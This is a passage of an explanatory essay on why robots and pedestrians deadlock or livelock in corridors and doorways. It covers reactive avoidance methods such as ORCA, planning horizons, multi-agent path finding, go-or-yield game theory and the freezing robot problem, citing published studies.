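Their hybrid method strengthens a small difference in the robots' current motion by making a robot do more of the avoiding if it tries to pass on the wrong side. If the current velocities already favour passing on the right, a robot that tries to pass on the left has to do all of the avoiding, while on the right it has to do only half. The robots can still start out on the wrong side, but they no longer settle into it, because the other side remains available at later steps.

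### Why ORCA groups jam

ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance) is a widely used successor to these methods. At every step, the robot solves a small linear program to find the collision-free velocity closest to its preferred one, assuming that each neighbour will do half of the avoiding. This closely resembles a control barrier function controller, which also returns the permitted velocity nearest to the one that heads for the goal. Both tend to be short-sighted when a robot can only make progress by first moving back.

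*C-Nav* (Godoy, Guy and colleagues, 2020) describes two groups that try to pass each other in a narrow hallway. Each agent computes the velocity that is best for itself at that moment, and the groups get stuck in the middle. But in a similar simulation with nine agents on each side of a corridor, all the ORCA agents eventually reached their goals. Agents that followed the social forces model, in which goals attract agents and other agents repel them, never got through. That model did better than ORCA at a narrow exit where everyone was going the same way, because the repulsion kept enough space between the agents for them to leave one by one.

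Godoy and colleagues' simulated warehouse is closer to the five-cell corridor. Eight agents had to swap ends through corridors that only one agent could use at a time. The ORCA agents failed to reach their goals in 18 of 100 runs, and in 92 of 100 when each agent also had to return to its starting point.

Short sight explains these failures better than exact ties, which are unlikely because Godoy and colleagues added small random changes to the preferred velocities to prevent symmetry problems, and had the agents update their decisions at slightly different times. Because the agents had no map of the warehouse, short sight may also have left some of them stuck behind a shelf, with no other agent involved. A path-finding program running above ORCA would be enough to fix that.

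Godoy and colleagues' own method, C-Nav, runs on top of ORCA and succeeded in every warehouse run. Each agent broadcasts the velocity it intends to take and considers eight preferred velocities instead of one, including several that lead backwards. It simulates each option two steps ahead and scores it by its own progress and by how much it frees its most constrained neighbours. The warehouse runs do not separate the effects of these features, but another comparison suggests that the scoring matters. When agents scored only their own progress, they did no better than plain ORCA in the two-way corridor or at the crowded exit. In those places, the option to back up was of little use to agents that did not consider their neighbours.

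### The reciprocal dance

Van den Berg and colleagues distinguish the weaving that plain velocity obstacles produce from what roboticists call a reciprocal dance. In a dance, the agents cannot agree on which side to pass, like Alphonse and Gaston in Oracle's tutorial. This can happen only where the passage is wide enough for two, so there is always a way through.

A dance can start only if one robot steps to its left and the other to its right, which puts both on the same side of the passage. The dance can then continue indefinitely if the robots' policy has no built-in preference for either side. Robot A leaning to its left is the mirror image of robot B leaning to its right by the same amount, so their shared policy moves both towards the opposite wall by the same amount. The induction for identical agents applies here too, with the mirror placed across the corridor between the two robots.

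A dance between slow robots wastes time, but between fast or heavy ones it can end in a crash. Two robots that approach each other at one metre per second and brake at half a metre per second squared each need a metre to stop. If they start four metres apart, they can spend one second dodging before they have to brake. At twice the speed, each needs four metres to stop, so they have to start braking when they are at least eight metres apart.

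*The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) describes how such a crash comes about. In Johnson's model, each agent pursues its goal freely as long as it has at least one path along which it could stop without entering space that any other agent might need to stop. When it is about to lose its last such path, it must make an emergency stop. If the agents' assumptions about each other are incompatible, they keep triggering emergency stops and then setting off again, which Johnson defines as a reciprocal dance. They remain safe only if they correctly estimate how much space they need to stop. This is difficult for a heavy vehicle, and every new start uses up some of the remaining distance.

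Johnson demonstrated this in a driving simulator. A human driver headed towards a stationary cyclist with the throttle fully open, as if asleep or looking at a phone, and a safety system intervened to try to prevent the collision. The system planned with only 90% of the car's peak braking, which should have left a margin, but it also used a simpler model of the car's motion than the simulator did. Near the cyclist, the car's speed rose and fell as control alternated between the driver and the safety system. With no further protection, the car hit the cyclist.

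Johnson compared two ways of preventing the crash, planning with 80% of peak braking throughout and gradually tightening the limits on the car's motion as it got closer to the cyclist. The second allowed higher speeds for most of the approach and kept the car slow and well clear of the cyclist at the end. The demonstration supports the claim about inertia and inaccurate models, but only one of the two parties was moving, and the oscillation was in speed along a straight line, so it doesn't show how often two vehicles that dodge from side to side would collide.

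### The same dance in people

Pedestrians sometimes dance too, even though they can see each other, anticipate and remember. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015) studied 17 pairs of students, all strangers, who walked towards each other along a line. The walkers took their first four steps on marked spots, in time with a beep in their headphones. They then entered a free zone, either 20 centimetres or two metres long, in which they had to get past each other. In half of the trials, the experimenters told each walker in advance which side to take.

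Honma and colleagues counted a wrong-way move whenever a walker started towards one side, by more than the normal sway of walking, but passed on the other. When the walkers chose their own sides, they made 57 such moves out of a possible 272, one per walker per trial. When the sides were fixed in advance, they made none. Because both walkers could make a wrong-way move in the same encounter, the 57 moves occurred in 29 to 57 of the 136 encounters. Two people who picked sides at random would get in each other's way more often, in half of encounters. No two walkers touched.

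The walkers hesitated longest and made the most wrong-way moves when three conditions coincided: their steps were synchronised, the free zone was two metres long, and one had started on the left foot and the other on the right. The synchronised steps fit the theory of ties, in which both agents must act at the same moment. The opposite starting feet fit it too, because one walker's left foot is on the same side of the corridor as the other's right, so two people in step will sway toward the same side.

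The timing of the wrong-way moves fits this explanation less well. On average, one walker started to move sideways about half a second before the other. Honma and colleagues conclude that the second walker was drawn to follow the first, as people tend to copy movements they see. If so, the human dance doesn't come only from two people deciding at once, because the second walker had a chance to see which way the first was going and followed instead of choosing the free side.

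The beeps and marked footprints probably made the dance more common than it is on the street. Honma and colleagues found ten cases in four hours of evening video shot from above a Tokyo pedestrian bridge. *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking* (Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) used a similar set-up with 45 pairs in Germany but let them walk at their own pace. Mutual hesitation was so rare that the researchers had to add trials in which displays told both walkers which way to go, often towards the same side, to collect enough examples to calibrate their measurements. Even then, some pairs sent towards the same side avoided getting in each other's way.

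The two experiments also gave different results for distance. Honma and colleagues saw the most trouble with the two-metre zone and suggested that extra time to predict the other person's move leads to more wrong predictions. In pilot trials, Sato and colleagues found that zones of 1.4 and two metres made the encounter so easy that hesitation became rarer, so they used shorter zones. The forced rhythm may explain the difference, since in Honma and colleagues' experiment the long zone caused significantly more trouble only when the walkers were in step and had started on different feet. People who walk at their own pace are seldom so well matched, and two metres gives them time to notice which way the other is already drifting.

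## Looking ahead: what planning adds and how far it must see

The premise that a reactive agent will not move away from its goal is easiest to test where there is no tie. For example, suppose A is in cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, beside the recess, and B is in cell 4. Agents that only step towards their goals stay stuck there, because stepping into the recess would leave A three cells from its goal instead of two.

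An agent that looks only a short way ahead can also get stuck when no other agent is in its way, as may have happened behind the shelves in Godoy and colleagues' warehouse. *Cooperative-ORCA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses ORCA to steer towards a waypoint, an intermediate target on its route. The agent gets stuck in an alcove because it would first have to move away from the waypoint to get out. Wu, Chen and colleagues solve this with a path-finding program that adds waypoints whenever an obstacle hides the current one.

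### How far ahead an agent must look

The planning horizon A needs depends on how far away the recess is. Suppose the recess opens *k* cells behind A, with B directly in front of A, so that *k* is 0 in the example above. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- An agent may enter a cell in the same step in which the other leaves it.
- B advances whenever it can, and A expects it to.
- The planner scores a plan by how much closer to their goals the agents are at the end of it, and A moves only if some plan scores higher than standing still.
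- Both goals are far enough away that nobody arrives before the plan ends.

To let B pass, A backs up *k* cells with B following, then steps into the recess while B takes the cell in front of it. In the next step, B moves on and A comes back out. The table shows this for a recess two cells back. An agent's progress is how many cells closer it is to its goal than it was at the start.

| Step | What A does | A's progress | B's progress | Total |
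|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | backs up | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | backs up | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | enters the recess | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | comes out behind B | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | drives on | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | drives on | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | drives on | 1 | 7 | 8 |

A planner that counts both agents' progress finds no gain in the first three steps, because B gains exactly what A loses, but it finds a gain in the fourth. In general, when the recess is *k* cells behind A, this planner needs a horizon of *k* + 2 steps. A planner that counts only A's progress needs 2*k* + 3 steps, because A takes 2*k* + 2 steps just to return to where it started. The two planners need horizons of two and three steps when A is right beside the recess, and 12 and 23 when the recess is ten cells back.

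If an agent may enter a cell only after the other has left it, the horizons grow to *k* + 3 and 2*k* + 5. The required horizon also depends on how the planner scores a plan. Some planners add up the distance to the goal over every step, so any ground A loses early counts against the plan at every step until A regains it. With a recess four cells back, such a planner needs 17 steps to find a gain for A alone, while one that scores only the final position needs 11.

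A queue behind B makes the difference between the two planners much larger. If *n* agents are coming the other way with no gaps between them, A has to wait in the recess for all of them, and a planner that counts only A's progress must look 2*k* + *n* + 2 steps ahead. A planner that counts everybody's progress would back A up even with a horizon of one step, because A loses one cell while several other agents each gain one. With a horizon that short, it would do this even without a recess, and A might have to back all the way out of the corridor.

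Whether foresight helps also depends on what A expects B to do. If A assumes that B will stay in its cell, every plan has the way ahead blocked, and retreating is not worthwhile at any planning horizon. A planner that treats other robots as fixed obstacles can fail in this way. Even a correct expectation must continue to hold as the agents move, because most planners carry out only the first step of a plan before planning again. If B follows A, each step back shortens the remaining retreat, and A keeps going. If B stays put and A comes to expect that, A's best plan is to return to the cell it has just left, and it may go back and forth without ever reaching the recess.

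### When the horizon is too short

Below these thresholds, a planner gets as stuck as a reactive agent. With the recess ten cells back, an agent that plans twenty steps ahead for its own benefit finds no plan better than standing still. At the next step it replans from the same position and gets the same result.

Path-finding programs that run for hours, as in a warehouse, often prevent collisions only within a window of the next *w* steps. If the window is too short, the shortest joint plan for A and B is to wait until it ends and then drive through each other. Each new plan again places the collision just beyond the window, so the agents keep waiting. Waiting until the window ends delays the pair by a total of 2*w* steps, and retreating into the recess delays them by 2*k* + 2. The retreat becomes the shorter plan once *w* is at least *k* + 2, which is the horizon derived above for a planner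 that counts both agents' progress. Li, Tinka and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, describe such deadlocks in windowed planning and have their program lengthen the window when too few agents are making progress.

Model predictive control works in a similar way for robots that move continuously. At every time step, the controller computes the best sequence of movements over a short horizon, carries out the first and starts again. Chandra and colleagues, whose 2023 controller is of this type, report a known weakness of including collision avoidance as a plain constraint on the plan. The constraint has no effect until the horizon reaches the obstacle, so the robot reacts only when it is already close. A longer horizon would fix this but slow down the optimisation, which has to run many times a second. Chandra and colleagues instead use a control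 barrier function, which restricts the robot's approach earlier.

At a doorway, reacting late makes passing harder but not impossible. Suppose two robots are half a metre long and drive at one metre per second. With a one-second horizon, they detect the conflict a metre away. The earlier formula gives the required speed ratio as 1 + *l*/*d* for robots of length *l* at distance *d* from the point of collision, so one robot must go 50% faster than the other. With a four-second horizon, 12.5% faster is enough. But in a corridor where one robot has to retreat, neither gets through if the horizon is one step too short.

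### How path finding clears a corridor

A program for multi-agent path finding can avoid both faults because it plans for all the agents at once. It chooses which agent yields, and it has an agent step backwards if that improves the joint plan.

Conflict-Based Search, a widely used method that finds the joint plan with the fewest total steps, starts by giving each agent its own shortest path. In the five-cell corridor, these paths put A and B in cell 3 together at step 2. It then splits the problem into two cases, one where A is barred from cell 3 at step 2 and one where B is. In each case, it computes a new path for the restricted agent, looks for the next collision and splits again. If A waits for a step, for example, it meets B between cells 2 and 3 one step later, which creates two more cases.

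The program always continues with the case whose paths have the fewest steps in total. The two shortest paths add up to eight steps, but the shortest plan that works takes eleven, six for A and five for B. So the program must rule out every case with a total below eleven before it accepts a plan in which one agent uses the recess. In a long corridor without a recess, there are far more such cases, because each short wait only moves the collision to another cell. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* therefore treats the whole corridor as a single conflict with two solutions. Either A stays out until B has come through, or B stays out until A has.

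Push and Rotate is a faster method that does not look for an optimal plan. It moves agents towards their goals one after another, pushes others out of the way, and swaps two neighbours where the passage branches. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* states that the method always finds a solution if there is one, provided every connected part of the map has at least two empty cells. The five-cell corridor and its recess easily meet this condition, since four of their six cells are empty.

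### Planning only after a deadlock

Constantly computing a joint plan for every robot takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary, because reactive agents manage well in open space. In *Distributed Multi-agent Navigation Based on Reciprocal Collision Avoidance*, Dergachev and Yakovlev (2021) therefore let agents follow their own paths with ORCA and use joint path finding only after a deadlock. An agent flags a possible deadlock if its average speed over the last few time steps has fallen below a threshold, and treats it as confirmed if at least one neighbour has also flagged one. The agent, its neighbours and their neighbours then exchange positions and next waypoints. Each of them builds the same small grid around the group and computes a joint plan on it for the whole group.

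Each agent runs the same deterministic solver on the same data, so all of them arrive at the same joint plan without a central computer, and each carries out its own part. In the proof about ties, identical agents with the same policy had to act alike, but here the method first assigns them different priorities at random, so the shared computation gives them different roles. The random priorities and the agents' messages break the tie, and one agent retreats as part of the joint plan.

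The agents first run Push and Rotate to make sure they have a plan, then run a version of Conflict-Based Search that guarantees a plan within a chosen factor of optimal. If the second program doesn't finish in time, they use the first plan. Dergachev and Yakovlev tested the method in simulation with 5 to 40 agents, using 250 problems for each number of agents on each of four maps. One map had two halls joined by a single narrow gap, with half the agents starting on each side. In some settings with tight passages, the success rate rose from 10–15% with ORCA alone to 95–99% with the method. The simulated agents knew the map, their own positions and their neighbours' positions perfectly, and moved exactly as commanded.

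The small grid limits the plan much as a horizon does, because it covers only the rectangle around the agents involved plus a margin that the user sets. If two agents meet in the middle of a long corridor and the margin doesn't reach an open space, the grid contains no place to step aside and the problem has no solution. The agents then go back to ORCA and most likely remain stuck. Dergachev and Yakovlev never saw Push and Rotate fail in their tests, even with a one-second time limit, but the gaps on their hall maps joined large open areas.

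*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* applies the same idea to robots with a learned reactive policy. It converts the joint plan into closely spaced waypoints for the robots involved, and the same learned policy steers towards them. The researchers compared the policy with and without the joint plan in simulation, at a doorway and in a five-metre single-lane corridor. A run counted as a success only if every robot reached its goal within 1,000 time steps without a collision.

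| Robots | Doorway, policy alone | Doorway, with path finding | Corridor, policy alone | Corridor, with path finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| 6 | 48% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 39% | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The paper reports 100 runs for each setting, but some of its figures, such as 15.63%, are impossible with 100 runs, so the real number is unclear. The difference is too large for this to change the conclusion. But the robots always started in fixed, symmetric positions, which makes a standstill especially likely for the policy alone. The paper also proves that the method clears a deadlock in finitely many steps if the local problem has a solution and there are enough empty cells. The proof assumes that the learned policy can follow the waypoints, and this assumption is the part most likely to fail on a real robot.

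In their survey, Chandra and colleagues judged ORCA with path finding much less favourably. They ran several methods with two agents at a doorway, at an intersection and in a hallway. They report that ORCA with path finding handled deadlocks badly, had a low success rate, moved jerkily and took the longest relative to the ideal time. They also quote the improvement from 15% to 99%, but describe it as a "safety rate" in simple or empty spaces. Dergachev and Yakovlev instead measured how often agents reached their goals, and the improvement came in tight passages.

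It is hard to tell why the results differ so much. The survey's table covers only cases where a method succeeded every time, so it doesn't show how often ORCA with path finding failed. The layouts also differed, and a small grid without room to step aside would make the method fail with only two agents. The 99% therefore shows what the method can do on suitable maps, but not how it will perform at a particular doorway.

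In the survey, IMPC-DR, a model predictive controller designed to prevent deadlocks, handled them best and typically succeeded in every run. At the doorway, a built-in left-hand rule meant that the left agent always went first, so the controller's success doesn't show what looking ahead can do alone.

### Planning to prevent a deadlock

The methods that wait for a standstill resolve deadlocks, while others try to prevent them. Chandra and colleagues note that prevention usually gives smoother motion, because robots need not stop first, but that wrong predictions can cause needless detours. The distinction is not always sharp, since the learned policy's helper in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* also triggers joint planning when two robots are each other's most urgent collision risk, which can happen while both are still moving.

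Wu and colleagues point out that two agents can enter opposite ends of a long corridor while they are still too far apart for ORCA to detect a conflict. Before any agent moves, their method, Cooperative-ORCA\*, uses a path-finding program to compute a rough joint plan for all the agents. It also finds the corridors on the map, which are chains of cells that each have at most two free neighbours. For each corridor, the method then lists which agents are due to go all the way through it and in which direction.

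When agents reach a corridor, they apply a rule instead of following the plan's timing, since real robots run late. Whichever agent enters first makes all those coming the other way wait until it is out. Agents going the same way enter one at a time. The rule prevents head-on meetings, so no agent has to retreat, and it removes the need for the long horizons calculated above. But it works only if one agent enters first. It can also be unfair, because if more agents enter behind the first one while it is still inside, those at the other end have to wait for all of them.

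With a crowd, waiting at the entrance is not enough, because agents at the back push those at the front into the corridor, where they block the agents coming out. Wu and colleagues therefore let waiting agents drift. A drifting agent has no destination and moves along with its neighbours, so the agents coming out can push through.

They tested this in simulation with 10 to 200 agents and 50 problems for each number of agents. On a map with two halls and one gap, Cooperative-ORCA\* solved nearly every problem at every number of agents. Plain ORCA with individually planned paths succeeded in fewer than 40% of problems with 30 agents, and almost never with more than 75. Without drifting, Cooperative-ORCA\* did as badly as plain ORCA on this map, even though the agents still had the joint plan and the waiting rule. In a warehouse with many parallel aisles, the joint plan mattered most, because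 it spread the agents across the aisles so that they seldom met.

Wu and colleagues also combined their method with Dergachev and Yakovlev's local path finding, which takes over when agents have stood still for 250 time steps, or 25 simulated seconds. On the two-hall map with 55 agents, path finding took over about 66 times per problem when combined with ORCA and 0.06 times when combined with their method. In the warehouse with 75 agents, it took over about 1,300 times with ORCA and about 3 times with their method.

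These tests also show that planning can come too late if it starts after agents have jammed, because they are often packed too tightly to reach the cells where the joint plan is supposed to start. Agents that wait at the entrance keep more space between them, and path finding works better when they do get stuck. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found that local path finding improved ORCA only a little, while Dergachev and Yakovlev found success rates of up to 99% with at most 40 agents.

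To prevent deadlock, the program needs a map and every agent's destination before the start. Computing the first joint plan also takes time, which Wu and colleagues left out of their running times. Even the combined method solved only about 60% of problems with 200 agents on a small map of connected rooms, where the agents took up 30% of the free cells.

### Changing speed early

Robots can prevent a deadlock at a doorway without a joint plan if they change speed in time. Chandra and colleagues' 2023 controller uses this idea. It measures how symmetric the encounter is by the angle between the line joining the two robots and the direction of their relative motion. An angle below about 0.3 radians, or 18 degrees, means the robots are on course to reach the doorway at nearly the same time, so the controller requires one to travel at least twice as fast as the other.

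The formula gives a speed ratio of two at one robot length from the point of collision, so the fixed factor of two leaves a margin further away. For three robots, Chandra and colleagues found by trial that the second should move at half the first robot's speed and the third at a third of the first robot's speed.

Both robots adjust their speeds by the smallest combined change that gives the required ratio. The slightly faster robot speeds up and the other slows down. If their speeds are 1.1 and 1.0 metres per second, the nearest pair with a ratio of two is 1.28 and 0.64, so the slower robot's speed changes twice as much as the faster one's. If the speeds are exactly equal, there are two equally good solutions, one with each robot in front, so the controller needs an auction to choose between them. If the speeds are nearly equal, a small measurement error could lead the two robots to choose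 different solutions, as happened with the real robots of Bettini and colleagues.

A person can't be expected to follow this rule, so a robot that meets a human makes the whole adjustment alone. If the robot is slower, it slows to half the person's speed. If it is faster, it speeds up to twice the person's speed, or to its own top speed if that is lower. Two of the robots in the study, a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Jackal, could reach at most 1.5 metres per second, which is only one and a half times the speed of a person walking at one metre per second. By the formula, that is enough if the robot and the person are both at least two robot lengths from the doorway and the person takes up about as much space as the robot.

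The robots do plan, since the controller optimises over a short horizon, but the speed rule uses only present positions and velocities, so a reactive agent could follow it too. The rule does not help in a head-on meeting, where one agent has to back up. The doorway tests did not include this case, because all the robots started on the same side, 1.8 metres from a gap about half a metre wide.

People also seem to benefit from adjusting early. In *Mutual Anticipation Can Contribute to Self-Organization in Human Crowds*, Murakami, Feliciani and colleagues (2021) had two groups walk through a corridor in opposite directions. Such crowds normally form lanes, each moving one way. When a few walkers were busy with their phones, the lanes took longer to form, and even the walkers without phones had more trouble avoiding collisions. The researchers conclude that people normally avoid collisions by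 each anticipating the other's movements. However, using a phone impairs more than anticipation, because a person looking at a screen also sees less of what is happening at that moment. The corridor was also wide enough for several lanes, so nobody had to back up to let others through.

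## When both agents plan but have no agreement

Dergachev and Yakovlev's agents all arrive at the same joint plan because they exchange data and have random priorities. Without these, two planners have to guess which plan the other is following. In the five-cell corridor, the plan in which one agent uses the recess is as short as the plan in which the other does, so identical planners may both choose to use it or both leave it to the other. With a longer horizon, they can see sooner that one of them must yield, but they still have no way to determine which one should.

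### Going and yielding as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a precise way to describe this problem. Suppose two robots reach a doorway together, and each must decide whether to go or yield before it sees what the other does. The table shows how many seconds each robot loses, counting a collision as ten seconds.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
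| A goes | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 2 |
| A yields | A 2, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

If B yields, A does best to go, since it then loses no time instead of 4 seconds. If B goes, A does best to yield, since it then loses 2 seconds instead of 10. The same is true for B, so the two stable outcomes are that A goes and B yields, or that B goes and A yields. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can lose less time by changing only its own choice. The pair loses 2 seconds in total in both outcomes, and each agent prefers the one in which it goes, so lost time gives no basis for choosing between them.

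In a third equilibrium, both robots choose at random. If B goes with probability *p*, A's expected costs are:

cost of going = 10*p*

cost of yielding = 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

Going and yielding are equally good for A when *p* is 1/3. A should go if B is less likely than that to go, and yield if B is more likely. When both robots go with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing its behavior alone. This is the only equilibrium in which both follow the same rule, so it is the only one available to identical planners with nothing to tell them apart.

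This result is poor because each robot loses an average of 10/3 seconds (about 3.33), while a robot that always yields to one that always goes loses only 2. The robots both yield in four out of nine encounters, collide in one, and get through without trouble in the other four.

A higher penalty for collisions makes them rarer, but both robots end up waiting more often. If the penalty is 100 instead of 10, each robot goes only about 4% of the time, and both yield in about 92% of encounters.

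### The regress of expectations

To apply the threshold of 1/3, A needs to know how likely B is to go. But B also plans, and its choice depends on what it expects A to do.

Suppose A assumes that B will drive on as if it were alone. A should then yield. But if B reasons the same way, B will also yield, so A should go. If B has worked that out too, B will go, so A should yield. Each further step of reasoning reverses the answer. Identical planners stop after the same number of steps, so each predicts the other wrongly, and they both yield or both go.

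A planner that reasons exactly one step further than the other correctly predicts what the other will do. If B stops at "yield" and A goes on to "B will yield, so I go", they pass. But if A takes another step, both yield. Deeper reasoning therefore helps only if the two depths happen to differ by an odd number.

If both robots plan again after each failure, the regress can become a livelock. When both have yielded, each sees the other waiting and may conclude the way is clear. Both then start, see each other start, and stop. The pattern resembles the weaving of robots that use plain velocity obstacles.

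The reasoning stops only when it reaches one of the three equilibria. If both agents expect A to go, then A goes and B yields, as both expected. The same holds, with the roles reversed, if both expect B to go. Something outside the reasoning, such as a convention or a message, has to determine which of these expectations they share.

### Teams limited to one strategy

Each robot in this game tries to reduce only its own lost time. Engineers who own both robots would rather reduce the total lost time, and they often give all their robots the same policy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams like this, where all agents receive the same payoff.

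In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose between two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same group. If both taxis must follow the same strategy, the best one is for each to toss a fair coin, which earns the team 1.5 on average. As long as one taxi tosses a coin, the other cannot improve that average.

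Emmons and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If no small change to the shared strategy improves the team's payoff, then no change by one agent alone improves it either, however large. Suppose one agent could help the team by switching to some action. If both agents shift 1% of their probability to that action, exactly one of them acts differently in about 2% of cases, which helps, and both do in only 0.01% of cases, which may hurt. If the shift is small enough, the benefit outweighs the harm, so the shared strategy can't have been the best one nearby.

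In the doorway, the two robots together lose 2 seconds if exactly one goes, 8 if both yield and 20 if both go. When both go with the same probability *p*, their expected total loss is 24*p*² − 12*p* + 8, which is lowest at *p* = 1/4. The pair then loses 6.5 seconds on average, or 3.25 each. That is slightly better than the selfish equilibrium at *p* = 1/3, but still more than three times the 2 seconds they would lose if one always went and the other always yielded. A selfish robot wouldn't keep to *p* = 1/4, because it could cut its own expected loss from 3.25 to 2.5 seconds by always going.

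The two robots can improve on the shared strategy by changing in different directions. If A becomes slightly more likely to go, the team does better if B always yields, and better still if A then always goes. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside certain degenerate games, the best shared strategy can be improved in this way exactly when it involves chance. In their experiments with randomly generated games of two to five players, the best shared strategy they found involved chance in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the setting.

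This matters for robots that learn a single policy by trial and error. Once training has settled on such an optimum, the team's result can improve only if at least two robots change. Robots with a shared strategy can still act differently. Emmons and colleagues point out that each agent's action depends on the state, and Bettini and colleagues' shared policy used differences in velocity to give the robots different roles.

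### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also get stuck because it doesn't predict how others will respond to it. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a sufficiently complex crowd finds every path forward unsafe and stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly all studies of robots among people before 2010 used a design called predict-then-act. The robot first predicts where each person will walk, then looks for a path that avoids all those places. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets three people walking side by side, 40 centimetres apart. If it predicts that they will all keep walking straight, it finds no gap wide enough. But if it headed for a gap, the people on either side might each move over by 15 centimetres, widening the gap to 70 centimetres.

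Trautman and Krause found that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty had much to do with freezing. Even a robot that knew exactly where the three people abreast would walk if they ignored it would find its way blocked, so a more accurate prediction of that kind doesn't help. Uncertainty can still leave a robot with nowhere to go if it avoids every place where somebody might be. If the likely sideways error in a person's predicted position grows by 20 centimetres per second, it reaches a metre in either direction after five seconds, which fills a corridor two metres wide.

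Two robots with this design can get stuck at an empty doorway, each waiting because it predicts that the other will drive straight through. In the game, this is the outcome where both yield. Neither robot can tell from its prediction that the other is waiting for it.

Observers can easily mistake other standstills for this one. On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco in what news outlets called a "standoff". ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video in which two cars appeared to have hit each other and a third, coming the other way, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. Waymo said, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The stated cause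 was therefore a collision, not a tie between identical planners, and no rule about who goes first would have cleared the street for the third car.

### Predicting everyone together

Trautman and Krause address this by predicting the robot's path and everyone else's together. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, uses a statistical model to predict a range of likely future paths for each person and for the robot, based on their movement so far. It then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two agents come too close. The robot follows its own path from the most likely combination. In the example with three people abreast, the likely combinations include some in which the robot enters a gap and its neighbours move over, so the robot keeps going.

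*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) extended the method to people with several possible goals. It reports 488 runs in dense crowds, which tested whether cooperation improves navigation. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) concluded that a model of cooperation is critical for a robot to be both safe and efficient in dense crowds.

A robot that plans by joint prediction relies on people to make room, so it can drive towards somebody who has not noticed it or does not intend to move. Joint prediction also takes much more computation in a crowd. If the robot can pass each person on the left or the right, there are 1,024 ways past ten people, and *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* notes that the number of samples a joint planner needs grows exponentially.

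Freezing is still a problem for recent methods. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports that the methods it used for comparison tended to get stuck in dense crowds moving against the robot, freezing often and moving abruptly. Its own robot finds and follows a group of people going roughly its way, which significantly reduced freezing. The robot then has less need to negotiate a gap for itself, but the strategy depends on somebody else going in the right direction, so it can't be used in a single-lane corridor where the only other agent is oncoming.

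*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate from people's movements how cooperative each one is, and a learned policy to adjust the planning horizon to suit the crowd. This combination also makes sense for a corridor, where retreating helps only if the other agent advances.

It is hard to judge how much progress these methods represent, because a method that gets through one crowd may freeze in a slightly denser one. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled crowd densities in simulation or test the robot at densities beyond those it trained on.

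Joint prediction doesn't break a tie either. If two identical robots, A and B, both use it at a doorway, the combination in which A goes first is as likely as the one in which B does. Each robot has to pick one, and if each picks the one in which it goes first, they will again be heading for a collision. Joint prediction works better with people partly because a person and a robot differ, and the person can adapt to a robot that has started to move.

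### Lazy and eager planners

Agents can sometimes manage without an agreed plan if they watch each other's moves and replan. *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) calls this implicit coordination. In its model, all agents want everyone to reach their destination, and each makes its own plan for the whole group. Only one agent moves at a time, and only into an empty cell. If several agents' plans begin with a move of their own, whichever acts fastest goes first. The others continue with their plans if they anticipated the move, and otherwise make new ones.

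Their example is a corridor of three cells in a row with a recess off the middle one. A square robot at the left end wants to reach the right end, and a round robot at the right end wants to reach the middle. There are two sensible joint plans:

- In five moves, the round robot goes through the middle cell into the recess, the square robot drives past to the right end, and the round robot comes out into the middle.
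- In seven moves, the square robot goes into the recess, the round robot drives past to the left end, the square robot comes out and drives to the right end, and the round robot returns to the middle.

Either plan works if both robots follow it. But if the square robot follows the five-move plan and the round robot follows the seven-move plan, each waits forever for the other to start.

Nebel and colleagues call an agent lazy if it sometimes plans for another agent to move next when it could make a move itself as part of a successful plan. Nebel and Mattmüller give an everyday example in their lecture slides *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019). Sarah knocks, and Jim and John can each open the door. If both are lazy, each plans for the other to open it, and Sarah stays outside.

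An eager agent chooses a successful plan that starts with its own move whenever one exists. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018), in *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, proved that eager agents avoid deadlock if each has a plan for every solvable situation that could arise. If one agent's plan calls for another to move next, the other agent can also find a successful plan that starts with that move and, being eager, will move instead of waiting.

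Eager agents can still get into a livelock. Nebel and colleagues place two agents on opposite sides of a ring of eight cells and have them swap places, which they can do by both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise. One agent steps clockwise, but the other has an anticlockwise plan and steps that way. The first then switches to an anticlockwise plan and the second to a clockwise one, so each steps back to where it started. This sequence can repeat forever, even though no single plan contains a loop.

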